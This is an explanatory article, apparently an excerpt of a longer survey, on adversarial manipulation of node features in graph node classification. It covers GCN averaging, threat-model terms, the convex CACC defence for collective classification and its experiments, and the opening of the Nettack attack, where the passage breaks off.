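# Adversarial manipulation of node features in graph node classification

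## Why changing one node's features can change its neighbours' labels

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as scientific papers linked by citations or social media accounts linked by friendships. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describe it, such as which words a paper contains. Node classification means predicting a label for every node, such as each paper's subject, when the correct labels of only a few nodes are available. Most current methods predict a node's label from its own features and those of nearby nodes, so an adversary who edits the features of some nodes can change the predicted labels of others.

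The models are mostly graph neural networks. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes them as the default choice for relational data and surveys twelve fields that use them, including recommendation, traffic forecasting and fraud detection. Several of these fields already have adversaries. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point to spammers who add false information to social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews.

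A graph network takes as input a table of links, A, and a table of node features, X, which has one row per node. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) divides attacks into structure attacks, which add or remove links, and feature attacks, which change entries of X and leave the links alone. The difference matters in practice because on a social network, for example, an account holder can edit their profile without anyone's help, but adding a friend usually requires the other person to agree.

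### How a graph convolutional network uses features

Neighbours are informative because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field, so the words in a paper's neighbours are evidence about its subject. Using the links can improve accuracy greatly when labels are scarce. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reported an accuracy of 0.798 for a two-layer network that used the links and 0.559 for one that did not.

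The standard model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its two-layer form is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

In the formula, multiplying X by $\hat{A}$ first replaces each node's feature row with a weighted average of that row and its neighbours' rows. The learned weights $W^{(0)}$ turn the averaged features into a shorter list of hidden numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The outer $\hat{A}$ averages these numbers over each node and its neighbours again, $W^{(1)}$ turns the result into one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

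Kipf and Welling build $\hat{A}$ by linking every node to itself, so that its own features stay in the average, and then rescaling by the number of links: $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, where $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $A+I$. In the average for a node with $d$ neighbours, the node's own features have weight $1/(d+1)$ and those of a neighbour with $e$ neighbours have weight $1/\sqrt{(d+1)(e+1)}$, so a well-connected neighbour counts for less. If all these nodes have the same number of links, the average is a plain mean.

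The outer $\hat{A}$ combines the hidden numbers of the node and its neighbours, and the inner $\hat{A}$ computes each neighbour's hidden numbers from the features of that neighbour's own neighbours. Once the weights are fixed, the prediction therefore uses the features of every node within two hops and no others. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, use this fact to make the problem smaller by keeping only the part of the graph that the analysed node's output depends on.

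An older approach, collective classification, labels linked items jointly. A program might guess the topic of each web page from its words and from the current guesses for the pages it links to, then repeat until the guesses settle. Changing one page's words can affect pages more links away than it could in a two-layer GCN, because each revised guess is used to revise others. Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, first worked out a defence against feature changes for this kind of classifier.

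Kipf and Welling tested their model on three citation networks, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) still uses all three to test attacks and defences.

| Network | Papers | Links | Classes | Features per paper | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708, on machine learning | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 words, present or absent | 140 |
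| CiteSeer | 3,327, on computer science | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 words, present or absent | 120 |
| PubMed | 19,717, on diabetes | 44,338 | 3 | 500 word weights | 60 |

Unlike the other two datasets, PubMed uses TF/IDF weights as features, according to LINQS, the research group that distributes the data. These weights grow with how often a word occurs in a paper and shrink with how common the word is in the collection. An adversary can add or delete a word in Cora, but can change a PubMed weight by a small or large amount. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of citations, so a paper's words affect the predictions for the papers it cites as well as for those that cite it.

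### A path of six nodes

Changing one node's feature can affect its neighbours' labels even in a small graph with no learned weights. Suppose six nodes form a path and have one feature each, with values +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 in order. A node's score is the mean of its own feature and its neighbours' features, and its label is the sign of the score. A score of zero leaves the label unchanged. An adversary now changes node 3's feature from +1 to −1.

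| Node | Feature before | Score before | Label before | Feature after | Score after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | + | +1 | 1 | + |
| 2 | +1 | 1 | + | +1 | 1/3 | + |
| 3 | +1 | 1 | + | **−1** | 1/3 | + |
| 4 | +1 | 1/3 | + | +1 | −1/3 | **−** |
| 5 | −1 | −1/3 | − | −1 | −1/3 | − |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | − | −1 | −1 | − |

Node 4's label flips although its own feature is still +1. Its score falls from (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 to (−1 + 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Node 3, the only node the adversary changed, keeps its label because the features of nodes 2 and 4 outweigh its own. A classifier that uses only each node's own feature would flip node 3's label and no others.

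Zügner and colleagues expected that links could make predictions more robust, because several nodes contribute to each one, or more fragile, because one manipulated node affects many. A single edit in the path shows both effects.

Node 4 is vulnerable because it is next to the boundary between the two groups. Reversing one of three equally weighted features moves a score by 2/3, which is enough to push node 4's score from 1/3 to below zero. Node 2 starts at 1, so it keeps its label after the same shift. The usual measure of how far a node is from changing label is the margin, which is the score of the correct or predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The label flips when the margin turns negative. In a plain mean over a node and its d neighbours, reversing one feature moves the score by 2/(d+1), so the shift is smaller for nodes with more neighbours and is only 1/5 for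 a node with nine. This fits the finding of Ngo and colleagues that nodes with many links are harder to attack, although most of the attacks they tested alter links.

A second averaging step extends the reach to two hops, as the second layer of a GCN does. Writing $x_i$ for the feature of node i, the score of node 4 becomes

$$\frac{x_2 + 2x_3 + 3x_4 + 2x_5 + x_6}{9}.$$

The multipliers count the two-step routes from each node to node 4, where staying at a node counts as a step. The original score is again 1/3. Reversing node 3 lowers it to −1/9 and flips the label. Reversing node 2, which is two hops away, lowers the score to 1/9, which is not enough to flip the label on its own. In a real GCN, learned weights and ReLU complicate this arithmetic and can make a distant feature matter more than a near one, but the routes are the same.

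### Three facts behind "non-i.i.d."

Most machine learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. As Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, this means that all training and test examples come from the same distribution, and each is drawn independently of the rest. Zügner and colleagues attribute the attack on a neighbour to the "non-i.i.d. nature of the data". This is fair shorthand, but it combines three facts that can occur separately, and only one of them lets an edit to node 3 affect node 4.

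Any adversary breaks the assumption that training and test data are identically distributed, whether or not the data form a graph. A model trained on ordinary photographs of stop signs may fail on a sign that somebody has altered to fool it, because the training distribution didn't include such signs. The same applies to a Cora paper with odd words planted in it, and would apply even if Cora had no citations.

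Links between items violate the assumption that the items are independent, even without an adversary. If one paper is about neural networks, the papers it cites probably are too. This kind of statistical dependence is called homophily, and it is the reason for using the links.

An adversary can also make inputs dependent when no links connect them. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) describes an attacker who sends ordinary test images to a classifier until it gets one wrong, then sends that image repeatedly. If the classifier has a 2% error rate, finding a mistake takes 50 images on average. An attacker with 10,000 attempts can then use the remaining 9,950 to repeat the mistake, which raises the overall error rate to about 99.5%. The repeated inputs are completely dependent, but the classifier still processes each image separately, so no image changes another's label.

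An attack on one node's features can change a neighbour's label only if the model's prediction for a node takes other nodes' features as input. Dependence between nodes in the data is neither sufficient nor necessary. The papers in Cora are plainly dependent, but a classifier that ignores the citations and looks only at each paper's words is immune to this attack. Conversely, if every feature were drawn independently and the links were placed at random, a GCN would still average over those links, so an edit at one node would still change its neighbours' scores, even though the averaging would have no statistical justification.

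Torkamani and Lowd write in *Adversarial Relational Learning with Antagonistic Costs* that earlier work assumed an adversary manipulates the features of each example independently. Collective classification violates this assumption because an object's label depends on the attributes or labels of related objects.

The immunity of a classifier that ignores links covers only attacks on a model that has already been trained, as Zügner and colleagues note in a footnote. An adversary who corrupts training examples changes the learned weights, and through them the labels of items that have no link to the corrupted ones. Ignoring links also lowers accuracy, by 24 percentage points in the comparison of two-layer networks in *Deeper Insights*.

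### What follows for attack and defence

Protecting a node's own features is not enough to protect its predicted label, because an attacker can change that label by altering the features of nearby nodes. In a two-layer GCN, an account's predicted label depends on the features of every account within two hops, so an attacker could change the label of a well-secured account by taking over a nearby one with a weak password.

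An analyst also can't work out worst cases one item at a time. If a classifier treats items separately, the analyst can find each item's worst case by searching over its own features, then add up the results to count how many items an adversary can flip. Both steps fail on a graph. The first fails because the search must also cover the features of nearby nodes. A Cora paper has 1,433 word entries, which allow about a million ways to alter two of them. If nine other papers lie within two hops, the adversary can choose from 14,330 entries, which allow about 103 million pairs.

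The sum fails because different nodes' predictions depend on the same features. In the six-node path, reversing node 4's feature flips node 4 but pushes its neighbour, node 5, from −1/3 to −1, further from flipping. An adversary limited to one change can therefore flip node 4 or node 5, but not both. Counting how many nodes one shared set of changes can flip is a separate problem.

Test nodes are often present during training. Kipf and Welling train on the labels of only 20 papers per class, but on the feature vectors of all papers. The training objective scores only the labelled papers, but the prediction for each one depends on the features of every paper within two hops, many of which are test papers. Training with the test nodes in the graph is called transductive learning. In inductive learning, the model trains on a graph without the test nodes and is applied to them only afterwards.

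If an adversary edits a test paper before transductive training, the edit affects both the learned weights and the later prediction. Zügner and colleagues therefore consider attacks on a model with fixed weights unrealistic in this setting, and they formulate the attack as two nested problems. The attacker searches for the most damaging features, but must evaluate each candidate using the weights that training on the altered data would produce.

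*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that attacking a trained model also gives a biased measure of defences if the training included the clean test nodes. A model can solve this task trivially by memorising an answer for each of those nodes and returning it whatever the adversary does later. It would look perfectly robust but be useless on a new node. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) treats attacks after training as mainly a concern for inductive learning, and attacks before training as mainly a concern for transductive learning. Not all researchers follow this division, and Ngo and colleagues, who aim for stricter evaluation, run both types of attack in the transductive setting.

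### The parts of a threat model

Whether a classifier is robust depends on what the adversary can do. A threat model specifies what the adversary can change, how much, when, with what knowledge and for what purpose. Goodfellow recommends defining it as a game, with permitted actions and losses for both attacker and defender.

Zügner and colleagues imagine a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and manipulates them to force a wrong prediction for an account the fraudster does not control. Suppose an online marketplace labels sellers honest or fraudulent, using their profiles and the profiles of accounts they have traded with. The fraudster controls three accounts that have traded with a competitor, and wants the marketplace to label the competitor fraudulent.

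The three hijacked accounts are the attacker nodes, whose features the fraudster can edit. The competitor is the target node, whose label the fraudster wants to change. This is an influence attack because the target is not among the attacker nodes. If the fraudster could edit only the competitor's own profile, it would be a direct attack. Reversing node 3 in the path is also an influence attack, with node 4 as the target.

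Budgets limit the amount of editing. Zügner and Günnemann use two: a local budget q, the most feature changes allowed at any one node, and a global budget Q, the most allowed over all nodes together. If X is the original feature table and $\tilde{X}$ the altered one, the adversary must satisfy

$$\|\tilde{X}-X\|_0 \le Q \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde{X}_n-X_n\|_0 \le q \ \text{ for every node } n,$$

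where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ from zero and the subscript n picks out one node's row. With q = 5 and Q = 12, the fraudster could make five changes at each of two accounts but only two at the third. Studies of link changes use similar limits: *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) sets a global budget for the whole graph and a local one for each node.

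Limiting the number of changes suits features that are either 0 or 1. Work on images usually limits the size of a change instead, measured by its Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares) or its largest single entry. Zügner and Günnemann point out that such limits, often below 0.1, rule out any change to binary features, since the smallest possible edit has size 1. Flipping k binary features has Euclidean length √k. For non-binary features such as PubMed's word weights or sensor readings, a Euclidean limit allows many small adjustments, while a limit on the count allows a few adjustments of any size that the data format permits.

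A budget is partly a research convenience. In image work, Goodfellow explains, it keeps changes small enough that the correct label stays the same, and he warns that games of this type are not models of real security problems. An influence attack mostly doesn't need a budget for that purpose, because the competitor's honesty does not depend on what three other profiles contain. The budget instead represents effort, or the risk that somebody notices.

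Attacks fall into two main types by timing. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the data after the model has finished training. In a poisoning attack, the adversary changes it before or during training, so the model learns from the altered data. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate change leads to a different trained model.

Ngo and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels, a grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. An attacker without the parameters usually trains a surrogate model to stand in for the real model, then picks changes that work against the surrogate, hoping they will also work against the real one.

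Authors do not use terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box" consistently, and Goodfellow complained about this in 2018 with regard to "black box". *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) calls its attacker black-box even though that attacker may obtain the graph and the training labels and train a surrogate on them. Such an attacker is grey-box under the definitions of Ngo and colleagues. It is therefore safer to compare attackers by what they have access to than by these terms.

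An attack may aim to change the label of one chosen node or to cause as many wrong labels as possible across the test set. Goodfellow uses "targeted" for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class, while Ngo and colleagues use it for attacks on chosen nodes, whatever the wrong class. The choice of nodes strongly affects reported success. A common procedure takes the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this selection includes too few nodes with many links and so makes attacks look stronger than they are.

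*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a threat model with all these parts. Sensors send readings to a central node, where a graph network looks for anomalies. The attacker wants to hide a real anomaly at a target sensor, or raise a false alarm there, by altering the readings of a few other sensors after the model is deployed. The budget limits how many sensors the attacker may use. The attacker obtains the full table of readings by intercepting traffic, and also knows the links between sensors. The attacker does not know the model's parameters or training data, but can send inputs to the model, observe the outputs and train a surrogate to imitate it.

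## An adversary who may edit any page in a set of linked documents

Before 2013, most research on adversarial learning dealt with items that a classifier scores one at a time. Lowd (2016), in *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, gives the example of a spam filter that adds up the weights of an email's words and blocks the email if the total exceeds 1.0. "Cheap" has a weight of 1.0 and "mortgage" 1.5, so an email with both words scores 2.5 and is blocked. The spammer then adds "Eugene" and "Oregon", which weigh −1.0 each, lowering the score to 0.5. After retraining, the weights are 1.5 for "cheap", 2.0 for "mortgage" and −0.5 for each place name, so the email scores 2.5 and is blocked again.

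A learner can also prepare for the worst edit. Torkamani and Lowd draw particularly on methods from 2006 and 2008, which assume that an adversary will delete or alter the most damaging features and choose weights that still work afterwards. These methods treat emails as independent of one another.

Web spam doesn't fit this assumption. Linked pages tend to be of the same kind, so a classifier can treat suspicious words on one page as evidence against the pages it links to. For the same reason, a spammer may be able to protect several pages by cleaning up one. Auction fraud is similar, and Lowd shows an example from a large auction site where confirmed fraudsters have dense links to a group of accomplices, a pattern that no single account's profile would reveal.

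Torkamani and Lowd first approached the problem in 2012 as a game in which a learner and an adversary take turns improving their positions. The adversary's part of the game was not convex, so a search could stop at a local optimum. The game was not guaranteed to have a unique equilibrium, and the results oscillated during training. Their 2013 method, Convex Adversarial Collective Classification (CACC), replaces the turns with a single optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle.

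### Scoring all the labels together

CACC builds on the associative Markov network described in *Learning Associative Markov Networks* by Taskar, Chatalbashev and Koller. A Markov network assigns a probability to every combination of labels by multiplying factors that each involve only a few items. The network is associative if every factor is at least as large when its items share a label as when they differ. Taskar and colleagues describe this pattern as "guilt by association".

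Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a set of linked pages, the score of a complete labelling y is

$$h(w,x,y)=\sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k\,x_{ij}\,y_i^k+\sum_{(i,i')\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,y_i^k\,y_{i'}^k .$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if page i contains word j and 0 otherwise, $y_i^k$ is 1 if page i has label k, and E is the set of links. The weight $w_j^k$ measures how strongly word j supports label k, and $w_e^k$ is a bonus for each link whose pages both have label k. All pages share the same weights, so a model trained on one graph can label another. The model predicts the labelling with the highest score.

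Here, unlike in a GCN, a neighbour's words affect a page's label only through the neighbour's own label, so editing one page can affect any page linked to it, directly or through other pages.

The link weights must not be negative, so agreement between neighbours can raise the score but never lower it. This restriction makes it feasible to find the labelling with the highest score. A graph of 100 pages with two possible labels for each page has 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, or about 10³⁰, and the search is intractable in general. With two labels and non-negative link weights, an algorithm can find the best labelling in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

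Suppose pages A and B are both spam and link to each other. Page A contains "casino" and "jackpot", which support the label "spam" with weights 2 and 1. Page B contains only "committee", which supports "honest" with weight 2. The bonus for a shared label is 2.5. An adversary then deletes "casino" from page A.

| Labels of A and B | Score before the deletion | Score after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
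| spam, spam | **5.5** | 3.5 |
| spam, honest | 5 | 3 |
| honest, spam | 0 | 0 |
| honest, honest | 4.5 | **4.5** |

Before the deletion, the model labels both pages correctly because the link outweighs the misleading word on page B. After the deletion, it wrongly labels both pages honest, although page B has not changed. A classifier that used only the words would get page A right and page B wrong in both cases. The links therefore raise the number of correct labels from one to two without an adversary, and lower it from one to none after one edit.

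Training looks for weights that put the true labelling $\hat y$ ahead of every rival labelling y by a sufficient margin:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(w,x,\hat y)-h(w,x,y)\ \ge\ \Delta(y,\hat y)-\xi\ \text{ for every } y.$$

$\Delta(y,\hat y)$ is the number of pages that the rival labeling gets wrong, so a rival labeling with more mistakes must score further below the true one. The slack ξ is the largest amount by which any rival labeling misses its required margin, and the constant C sets how heavily the objective penalizes that slack. The other term keeps the weights small, since otherwise the learner could widen every margin just by scaling the weights up.

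In the two-page example before the deletion, the labelling "honest, honest" has two mistakes, so its score should be 2 below that of the correct labelling. It is only 1 below, so the slack is 1. Each rival labelling has its own constraint, and there are far too many to list. Only the worst rival determines ξ, so the program can replace all the constraints with a single one that contains a search for that rival.

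### Adding the adversary

Torkamani and Lowd assume that an adversary sees the trained weights and then changes up to D entries of the feature table, anywhere in the graph. This is an evasion attack by a white-box adversary. In the terms of the threat model described earlier, D is a global budget Q, and there is no local limit on the changes to any one page. If $\hat x$ is the original table and x the altered one, the number of changes is

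$$\sum_{i,j}\left(x_{ij}+\hat x_{ij}-2x_{ij}\hat x_{ij}\right)\le D .$$

Each term is 0 if an entry is the same in both tables and 1 if it differs. The original entries are known constants, so the expression is linear in x.

The search for the worst rival labelling now becomes a search for the worst combination of rival and edits:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\ h(w,x,y)-h(w,x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y).$$

An edit can help the adversary by adding support for the wrong labels or by removing support for the right ones. With D = 1 in the two-page example, deleting "casino" from page A puts "honest, honest" ahead by 1 when it should be behind by 2, so the slack rises from 1 to 3. Adding "committee" to page A would raise the slack by the same amount.

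Checking every combination is impossible even for small graphs. A graph with 100 pages and 30 possible words has 3,000 page-word entries. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose ten of them, and each would have to be checked with 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. Linear programs can be solved much faster, but they allow only sums of unknowns multiplied by constants. The adversary's problem also multiplies unknowns together, both the labels of linked pages and features with labels.

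Torkamani and Lowd handle the product of a feature and a label the same way Taskar and colleagues had handled the product of two labels. They replace $x_{ij}y_i^k$ with a new variable $z_{ij}^k$ that can exceed neither $x_{ij}$ nor $y_i^k$. Since the program maximises and the weights are not negative, it raises $z_{ij}^k$ to the smaller of the two values, which equals their product when both are 0 or 1. This would not work with a negative weight, because the program would then set $z_{ij}^k$ to zero even when the product is 1.

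With the constant terms left out, the adversary's problem becomes

$$\max_{x,y,z}\ \sum_{i,j,k} w_j^k\left(z_{ij}^k-\hat y_i^k x_{ij}\right)+\sum_{(i,i')\in E,\;k} w_e^k\,y_{ii'}^k-\sum_{i,k} y_i^k\,\hat y_i^k ,$$

where $y_{ii'}^k$ replaces the product of the two labels on a link. The first sum is the support that the altered words give to the rival labelling minus the support they give to the true one. The second adds the rival's link bonuses, and the third subtracts one for every page that the rival labels correctly. To make the program linear, features and labels may take any value between 0 and 1, with each page's label values adding up to 1.

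### One problem instead of two

This linear program finds the worst attack for given weights, but the learner needs weights that minimise the maximum harm an attack can do. Solving that problem directly would be slow, because each trial set of weights would require solving the linear program again.

Duality removes the nesting. Every linear program that maximises has a dual, a minimisation with the same optimal value, and any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the original maximum. The learner can therefore look for weights together with a dual solution that certifies a low value of ξ, without computing the worst attack explicitly. Both searches are now minimisations, so the solver can do them together.

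Taking the dual also removes the remaining products of unknowns. In the adversary's program the weights multiply x, y and z, but in the dual they appear only in sums inside the constraints. The result is a convex quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, so any local minimum is also a global one. Torkamani and Lowd report that the number of constraints grows linearly with the number of nodes and links, and that most problems in their experiments took less than a minute on one processor core.

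A real adversary can't delete half a word, but the adversary's program might have a fractional optimum. In that case, replacing the product with z is no longer exact. For example, if a feature and a label are both ½, their product is ¼ but z can be ½, so the program overstates the damage.

Torkamani and Lowd state a theorem that, with two classes, the adversary's program always has an optimum in whole numbers. Their proof first replaces the limit of D changes with a penalty for each change. It then uses the fact that, at the learned weights, each word supports only one of the two classes. If a word had positive weights for both, subtracting the smaller weight from both would shrink the weights without increasing the slack.

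A feature can then act as a small node with its own label. For a word that supports "spam", a page's entry is labelled "spam" if the word is present and "honest" if it is absent, and the entry links to its page with the word's weight as the bonus. The adversary must now find the best labelling of a larger associative network. Such a network has a whole-number optimum when there are two classes, because all the fractional values can move together by a small amount in either direction without breaking a constraint. The objective changes linearly, so at least one direction does not lower it. Repeatedly moving in such a direction until some values reach 0 or 1 eliminates all the fractions.

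The argument works for a penalty per change, but it doesn't fully carry over to a fixed limit on changes. Consider a single page with two words, each with weight 0.8 for the page's true class, and let D = 1. Deleting one word leaves the true class ahead by 0.8 when the required margin is 1, so the slack is 0.2. The linear program has a solution with a larger slack, 0.5, which deletes half of each word and splits the page equally between the two classes. This also uses one change in total. No penalty per change reproduces the limit, because the adversary prefers to delete both words when the penalty is below 0.5 and neither when it is above 0.5.

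The program therefore guards against an adversary who makes at most D changes on average, such as one who tosses a coin and deletes either both words or neither. It never underestimates the damage from D real edits, so the protection holds, but the weights may be more conservative than necessary. The program is still convex and solvable in polynomial time. No theorem covers more than two classes, but in experiments on Reuters articles, which have four classes, every solution consisted of whole numbers, so the gap may matter less in practice than in theory.

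### Four classifiers under attack

Torkamani and Lowd compared CACC with three other classifiers. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that gives each feature a weight and separates the classes by the widest margin it can. Another, SVMInvar, trains an SVM against a worst-case adversary.

| Classifier | Uses links | Trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | No | No |
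| SVMInvar | No | Yes |
| Associative Markov network | Yes | No |
| CACC | Yes | Yes |

All four models are versions of the same program. Setting D to zero in CACC gives the ordinary associative network, setting the link weights to zero gives SVMInvar, and doing both gives the SVM. Comparing them therefore isolates the effects of links and adversarial training better than comparing unrelated models would.

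The synthetic data consisted of ten random graphs, each with 100 nodes in two equal classes and 30 possible words. A node had eight neighbours on average, seven of them in its own class. In half of the nodes, about two words indicated the right class, one the wrong class and three neither. The other half had about one word for each class and three neutral ones, so a classifier could determine their class only from their links.

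For the second dataset, the researchers took 1,490 political blogs from the 2004 US election, with their links and liberal or conservative labels, and collected the words the blogs used in 2012. They removed blogs that were defunct or had turned into spam, kept the 100 most informative words, and split the remaining blogs into two groups with no links between them. They trained on text from early May and tested on text from late May, so the topics could shift even without an adversary.

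The third dataset contained Reuters news articles about crude oil, grain, trade and foreign exchange, with 200 words as features. The articles had no links, so the researchers linked each one to the two with the most similar text. According to Lowd, they divided the articles into seven periods with 300 to 400 articles each. They tested each model on articles from the period after the one it was trained on.

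The simulated adversary attacked each classifier separately, with full knowledge of its weights. It used the linear program above to maximise the margin loss, because maximising the number of errors directly is typically NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. CACC is trained to reduce this same loss, which may give it some advantage over the other classifiers. An adversary who maximised the number of errors might have found different edits.

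Test budgets ranged from 0 to 25% of the features present in the data. If this means the words that occur, a synthetic graph has about 550 of them, and the largest budget allows about 137 changes, more than one per node. This makes the adversary strong, because only 50 of the nodes have informative words, and in those the correct class leads by about one word on average. If all words had equal weight, 50 deletions, or a budget of about 9%, would cancel that lead.

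Under attack, CACC had the lowest error at almost every budget on all three datasets. Without an adversary, it performed about as well as the ordinary associative network and appeared slightly better on the blogs, perhaps because training for an adversary also prepared it for the change of topics.

The ordinary network had lower error than SVMInvar while the adversary was weak, because links helped it classify nodes whose words were unclear. Once the adversary's budget passed a certain point, SVMInvar had the lower error, although it ignored links entirely. The same reversal occurs in the two-page example, where links correct the classification of a bad page as long as its neighbour looks bad too, but spread the mistake when the neighbour starts to look innocent.

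On the political blogs, the network's error jumped rather than rising gradually. Torkamani and Lowd trace this to one or two of the eight cross-validation folds, which are separate splits of the data into training and test sets. In those folds, the adversary had changed enough labels that a typical link favoured the wrong label, and the network did worse than even the ordinary SVM. They conclude that relational classifiers are potentially more vulnerable than non-relational ones. The evidence for a sudden collapse is weak because it comes from so few folds, but the same effect appeared more gradually on the synthetic graphs and the Reuters articles.

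When the adversary flipped entries at random, all the classifiers remained nearly as accurate as on clean data, even at high budgets. *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Torkamani, 2016) repeats this result in an extended account of the experiments. Random edits probably largely cancel out, since some support the right label and many involve words with little weight. A classifier's performance on noisy data is therefore a poor predictor of its performance against an adversary who can choose the edits.

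Preparing CACC for a 20% adversary had little effect on its accuracy on unaltered data, although robustness often reduces that accuracy. Error rose by less than 1% on the synthetic graphs and the Reuters articles, and fell slightly on the blogs. A defender rarely knows the adversary's budget in advance, but if overestimating it does so little harm, the defender can safely assume a strong adversary.

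The learned weights suggest why CACC is harder to attack. On the blogs, the ordinary network gave a few words very high weights, while CACC kept its weights in a narrower range. When each word supports only one class, a single edit can change the gap between the true labelling and a given rival by at most the largest word weight, and D edits by at most D times that weight. Keeping the largest weight small therefore limits the damage an attacker can do.

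This observation led to a simpler defence. Torkamani and Lowd later showed that training against certain adversaries is equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights, in one case on the largest weight, so the learner doesn't have to simulate an attack. Lowd notes that the equivalence requires a slightly different adversary, one who shifts the model's combined feature counts rather than individual entries.

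### What the method leaves out

Torkamani and Lowd acknowledge that real adversaries usually don't have perfect access to a model's parameters, but they tested only the two extremes, full knowledge and random edits. An adversary who trained a surrogate model, or who learned about the model by querying it, would probably do less damage than one with full knowledge and more than one making random edits.

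Letting the adversary edit any page is also unrealistic for many applications. A spammer can rewrite spam pages but usually not a university's website. Concentrating every edit on one page is unrealistic too, since a page whose words have all changed would be easy to notice. Because the method accepts any linear limit on the edits, Torkamani and Lowd suggest restricting the adversary to spam pages, giving each page its own local budget, or setting separate budgets for a page's title and body. Local budgets add only one linear constraint per page, and the training problem remains convex. Torkamani and Lowd did not test these variants, and all their results use a single budget for the whole graph. Local budgets reappear in later work on neural models.

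The method assumes fixed links, although spammers do create links, for example by posting comments on unrelated blogs. It can't treat a link as another feature, because the argument for two classes relies on each feature supporting one label or the other, as a word does. A link instead supports agreement between two pages, whichever label they share. Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, later trained an associative Markov network against an adversary who deletes or adds links, again using a linear relaxation and duality. In their tests, changing a small portion of the links made the ordinary network less accurate than a linear SVM, while the robust network stayed more accurate than the SVM even after much larger changes.

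The requirement that links favour agreement also excludes some kinds of fraud. The auction fraudsters in Lowd's example connect mainly to accomplices, so a model with separate labels for the two groups would need to reward links between different labels, which an associative network can't do. Giving both groups the same label would avoid the problem, but the model could then no longer distinguish fraudsters from accomplices.

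Finally, the graphs were small. The political dataset started with 1,490 blogs, each Reuters period had 300 to 400 articles, and the features recorded whether each of at most 200 words was present. Torkamani and Lowd describe web spam as a larger and more realistic problem for future work that would also require numeric features and training with only some of the labels known. Few researchers took up the problem in this form. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) still called adversarial collective classification largely unexplored, although several groups had already published attacks on graph neural networks.

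## Misleading one chosen node through its neighbours: Nettack

Averaging over neighbours could make a node's predicted label more stable or let anyone who controls a neighbour manipulate it. Zügner and colleagues thought nobody could predict which effect would dominate, so they designed an attack called Nettack and measured the damage it did. Theirs was the first study of adversarial attacks on graph convolutional networks.

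Nettack's attacker controls only certain nodes and wants to change the label of a single node, whereas the 2013 adversary could edit every page.

### Attacker nodes, a target and one budget

The attacker chooses a target node, $v_0$, and can make changes only at a set of attacker nodes. In a direct attack this set contains only the target, and in an influence attack it excludes the target.

Nettack can change both features and links, and every change counts towards one budget, Δ:

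$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}\right|+\sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right|\le\Delta .$$

Nettack's budget counts flipping one word the same as adding or removing one link, although a real attacker would often find the word much easier to change. The budget has no separate limit for each node, so the attacker may make all the changes at one node.

The attacker wants some other class c to overtake the target's current class, $c_{old}$, by as much as possible:

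$$\max_{(A',X')}\ \max_{c\neq c_{old}}\ \ln\frac{Z^*_{v_0,c}}{Z^*_{v_0,c_{old}}} .$$

$Z^*$ contains the class probabilities from a model retrained on the altered graph. An exact search would have to train a new model for every candidate alteration, or about a million models for two word changes in a single Cora paper.

Nettack trains one surrogate model on the clean graph and uses it to choose all its changes. Zügner and colleagues then trained the real model on the altered graph and checked the label it gave the target node. To succeed, the changes must work on a different model from the one used to choose them, even when that model is trained on the altered graph.

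### Scoring a change with a simpler model

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step. The two rounds of averaging then combine into $\hat{A}^2$ and the two tables of weights into a single table W, so the class scores are $\hat{A}^2XW$. The surrogate also doesn't need softmax, since the attacker only compares two log-probabilities at one node and softmax subtracts the same amount from both. The attacker tries to raise the surrogate loss,

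$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max_{c\neq c_{old}}\left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v_0c}-\left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v_0c_{old}} .$$

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so the label flips when the loss becomes positive.
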